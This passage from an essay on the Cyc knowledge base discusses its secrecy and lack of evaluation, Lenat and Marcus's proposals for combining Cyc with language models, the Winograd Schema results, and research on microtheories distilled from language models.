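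Marcus thought Cyc's biggest problem, from an academic point of view, was that it was proprietary. Davis and Marcus wrote in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had achieved or what share of its knowledge was common sense. If this explanation is right, the idea may have been sound, but other researchers never had the chance to use or correct it.

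In *Evaluating CYC*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) observed that researchers who needed knowledge about the world turned to Wikipedia, the dictionary database WordNet, or almost anything but Cyc. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract their algebra from Wikipedia articles. He thought it worth finding out whether the field was foolishly neglecting a valuable resource or Cyc didn't offer what researchers needed.

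Davis admitted that Cyc is hard to test. Checking whether its assertions are true would reveal little, because people wrote them carefully and nearly all are presumably true. What matters is how much of common sense they cover, and nobody has a list of common sense to compare them with. He suggested taking samples of everyday inferences and sorting Cyc's failures by cause:

- The knowledge base lacks the necessary knowledge.
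- The knowledge is there, but the engine's methods are too weak to use it.
- The engine could find the answer but takes too long.
- The engine finds the right answer and prefers a wrong one.

This sorting would have helped a lot to separate the rival explanations. Many failures of the first kind would suggest that people hadn't written enough, and many of the others would suggest problems with the logic or the engine. Davis thought four or five outside experts could do the work in several months each, spread over a couple of years, with a Cycorp employee helping. Cycorp never published an evaluation of this kind.

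Secrecy can't fully explain the outcome, because outsiders had parts of Cyc for years. But OpenCyc lacked most of the common-sense rules and ResearchCyc was hard to use, so nobody knows how many researchers would have used a version that was both complete and easy to use. Cycorp also had reasons for secrecy, since it depended on contracts for income and Lenat was unimpressed by open-source software.

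Kenneth Forbus's group was able to build on Cyc. He told Marcus that the group had used Cyc's representations for decades, and that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to a significant part of common sense. He also considered it more expressive than the billion-fact knowledge bases now common in industry.

### Lenat and Marcus's case for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc was worthwhile because it supplies what language models lack. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, including explaining its answers, revising them when new information arrives, and reasoning within and across contexts. In their view, the chatbots of 2023 were weak at most of these. ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Such examples don't show how models perform in 2026.

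The two authors proposed five ways of combining Cyc with a language model:

1. **Checking.** Each system would try to explain the opposite of what the other had asserted. A claim for which Cyc can find no logical argument would become suspect, and so would a conclusion of Cyc's that almost never appears in human writing.
2. **Training data.** Cyc would generate millions or billions of true statements that nobody bothers to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. It could also remove false sentences from training text, or correct them by adding the context in which they are true.
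3. **Knowledge entry.** The model would translate English into rough CycL, and Cyc would correct it. In the other direction, Cyc would turn its own assertions into English for the model to translate back. Because Cyc already has the right answer, each attempt would give the model a correction to learn from.
4. **Inference.** Cyc would work out what follows from the last few things said in a conversation, and the model would put the results into English.
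5. **Explanation.** Cyc would find the reasons behind a statistical pattern.

The fifth proposal came from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had data on patients' genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the correlations were misleading. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could lead from a mutation to a disease, for instance through a gene, the protein it encodes and a reaction the protein speeds up. A chain often implied something else the researchers could look up, such as a slightly raised level of active vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus did not report how many chains passed this check.

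They supported the other proposals with arguments and one example of a translation, but offered no trials. Stephen Wolfram, who builds a different system of hand-curated knowledge, agreed with them in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. He did not necessarily share their method, and asked how to encode that knowledge.

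### Whom "they" refers to

One of Lenat's examples allows a direct comparison with language models. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. Lenat wrote in 1995 that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", and that a program could answer them easily if it already had a few facts about police and demonstrators.

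Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recount what happened when researchers made a test out of such pairs. They named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a similar pair about city councilmen and demonstrators. The two sentences in each pair differ by only a word or two and have opposite answers, so a program that always picks the nearest noun, or always picks the police, gets one right and one wrong, for the same 50% score as guessing.

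| Date | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Public contest | Little better than chance |
| May 2019 | 273 of the original sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | A related set, WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences | 90.1% |
| 2023 | WinoGrande, a larger and harder set (GPT-4) | 87.5% |

The first four rows come from Kocijan and colleagues, and the last from OpenAI. People score about 94% on WinoGrande. In March 2020, Lenat was still pointing to language models' low scores on it.

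The successful programs had been trained first on huge amounts of ordinary text and then on similar problems. In a simple version of the method, the program replaces "they" with each candidate and compares how probable the resulting sentences are. "The police arrested the demonstrators because the police feared violence" is more probable than the version in which the demonstrators feared it. As of 2026, ordinary chatbots resolve Lenat's pair without special training and can explain their choice.

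Cyc would instead weigh the arguments for each reading, using rules such as "if you fear that a group will turn violent, you have a reason to arrest its members", and could list every rule it used. Davis suggested in 2016 that Cyc might be especially good at ruling out impossible readings of pronouns, but Cycorp published no results, so only the language models have scores.

The scores refute Lenat's claim in the sense that mattered most to his plan, because a program can learn to resolve these pronouns from text without anyone first writing a million axioms. He was right about the statistical methods of 1995, which mostly counted which words occur together. He may also have been right that the reader needs knowledge about police and demonstrators, since a model might have picked up that knowledge from its training text.

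How much common sense the scores show is a separate question. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he had been right, although two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create the test and had expected a program that could pass it to have much broader knowledge. Their conclusion has some basis, even if they could be accused of raising the standard after programs met it. A test built around one type of sentence leaves most of everyday life untested, and a model may have seen the original sentences in training, since they have been online for years.

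Researchers have since looked for weaknesses that a single score hides. Marcus complained in 2023 that a model might answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. *WinoWhat* (2025) provides paraphrases of the WinoGrande sentences, sorted by the kind of common sense they need, so researchers can test for this. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures whether language models take hidden constraints into account. A popular example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. You should drive because the car has to be there, even though the short distance suggests walking.

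The car wash question resembles Lenat's umbrella rule. "If it's close, walk" is a good rule with an unstated condition, and the condition fails here. A language model that answers "walk" would probably still answer correctly if you asked whether a car wash needs a car. It fails to use a fact that it could have used, much as Cyc does when someone forgets a `genlMt` link.

### What explicit contexts still offer

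Language models have weakened one argument for microtheories, that a program needs them to keep fiction apart from fact. A model trains on novels and zoology textbooks mixed together, yet current chatbots can tell you that Count Dracula is a vampire and that there are no vampires. The wording of the question usually indicates which world you mean. Cyc gives both answers too, but somebody must first build `DraculaMt` and `RealWorldMt`, and the user must ask in the right one.

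An explicit context does let you inspect and change the separation. A builder can list everything visible from `DraculaMt`, find the assertion that vampires fear garlic, and delete it. Cyc then withdraws the conclusions that depended on it. You can ask a language model to suppose that vampires don't fear garlic, which is a little like creating a temporary microtheory. But that instruction is only part of the text the model takes into account, and nothing guarantees that every later answer will follow it.

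A microtheory can also state the assumptions behind its rules. A company could write down that a set of tax rules applies only to residents and only to one year, and Cyc would use the rules only where that microtheory is visible. However, Cyc's early builders wrote down few of their assumptions, so the formalism made this care possible but did not ensure it.

Lenat and Marcus valued traceable reasoning most among Cyc's advantages. Each step in a Cyc argument uses a particular assertion, and Cyc records who entered it. A language model can also write a convincing explanation, but that explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring programs to explain their choices in the Winograd test, and Kocijan and colleagues later thought this might have been a better measure of understanding.

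An inspectable argument can still be wrong. In Lenat and Marcus's own example about Fred from Vitoria, Cyc's rules favor the argument with the false premise. But a reader can see that premise and correct it, which matters more for a medical decision than for a trivia question.

### Microtheories distilled from a language model

Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, tried to get some of these advantages without writing the knowledge by hand. They had a language model write down what it would need to answer questions on a topic, and then reduced the result to a short list of general statements. They called the list a microtheory, after the logical kind, but its contents are English sentences. They started from exam questions in school science and in medicine, and the method worked like this:

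1. They gave GPT-4 each training question with its answer options and asked for facts that support the right answer.
2. They had the model discard statements about the particular question, such as "the man is running", and keep the general ones.
3. Other programs removed paraphrases, along with statements that another statement already implied.
4. A reasoning program tried to prove the right answers from what remained and recorded which statements it used.
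5. An optimization program chose the most useful statements up to a fixed number, such as 100 or 1,000.

The last step avoids near-duplicates. For example, "force equals mass times acceleration" and "the force needed for a given acceleration depends on the mass" would help with mostly the same questions, so a short list needs only one of them.

For science, 854 training questions produced 20,561 statements, which the third step cut to 8,722. Weir and colleagues then tested whether the statements helped a program that had to prove its answers from written sources. On new questions, the program could prove 84% of the correct answers with Wikipedia alone and 92% with Wikipedia and all 20,561 statements. When the program had to choose among the options itself, its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73% with 1,000 selected statements and to 78% with all of them. The test had 249 questions, so these gains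 came to about ten and 22 more correct answers, respectively.

The comparison with handwritten knowledge is more relevant to Cyc. WorldTree contains 12,657 facts about elementary science, which people wrote at considerable expense. The machine-made microtheory let the program prove about as many answers with 1,000 statements.

Medicine was harder than science. At least one of the 100 best science statements was highly relevant to a new question 72% of the time, compared with 30% for medicine. Weir and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% with the full set of statements would take about 940 training questions for science and 8,953 for medicine. Their medical advisers explained that medicine has fewer general principles and many isolated facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. Cyc's builders similarly found in commercial work that each new field needed its own knowledge.

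These microtheories lack much of what makes Cyc's useful. They have no domain assumptions or `genlMt` links, and the set of questions defines the topic. A trained model also judges whether one sentence follows from others, so a "proof" is a series of plausible steps, and its sentences might not logically entail the conclusion.

Proving answers from written statements also lowered accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 96.3% when it answered the harder questions from the same science collection directly. The two tests used different selections of questions, but the 18-point gap suggests that the statements and proofs left out much of the information GPT-4 relied on to answer.

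### When a model writes the logic

Lenat and Marcus tried the more ambitious version, in which a model writes CycL. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether you had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day in September 2022. The result at first amazed Cycorp's staff. Then they noticed that it made the date the thing that touched the object, omitted "you", and gave several relations the wrong name or the wrong number of arguments. They still thought it might be less work for Cyc to start from this garbled translation than from the English alone.

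GPT-3 dates from 2020, and this was a single sentence. Language models in 2026 write long proofs that a proof checker accepts, so the grammar of a formal language is a much smaller obstacle than it was. Cyc's checks would also catch many of GPT-3's mistakes. For example, the rule that only an animal can touch something would reject a date as the thing doing the touching.

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it can't confirm a common-sense rule like "people usually dislike being woken". Lenat and Marcus proposed that Cyc check whether it can already prove or disprove each new assertion. This would catch duplicates and conflicts with existing knowledge, but it would miss false rules on subjects Cyc has no knowledge of and true rules placed in the wrong microtheory.

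If a model wrote the statements, people would therefore spend their time checking them instead of writing them. At Lenat's figure of 80 minutes per rule, writing 20,561 statements by hand would take almost 14 person-years. Checking the same number at one minute each would take about two months. This comparison overstates the time saved, because Lenat's figure covered formal rules, including testing and debugging, and English statements about school science are simpler. It also leaves out computing time. Weir and colleagues estimated that building the larger medical microtheory would take hundreds of thousands of calls to a language model.

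Spending a minute on each of Cyc's 30 million assertions would take 250 person-years, an eighth of what the project took. But spending five minutes choosing the right microtheory for each would add 1,250. Weir and colleagues avoided that work because each topic's questions determined where its statements belonged. A general knowledge base would need a program to place its statements, and in Cycorp's experiments such programs learned from choices that people had already made.

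A model could also do the checking, which would remove most of the remaining human work. But the checker may miss the same things as the model that wrote the rules. If a model writes a rule about short trips and overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash, a second copy of the same model may well approve the rule.
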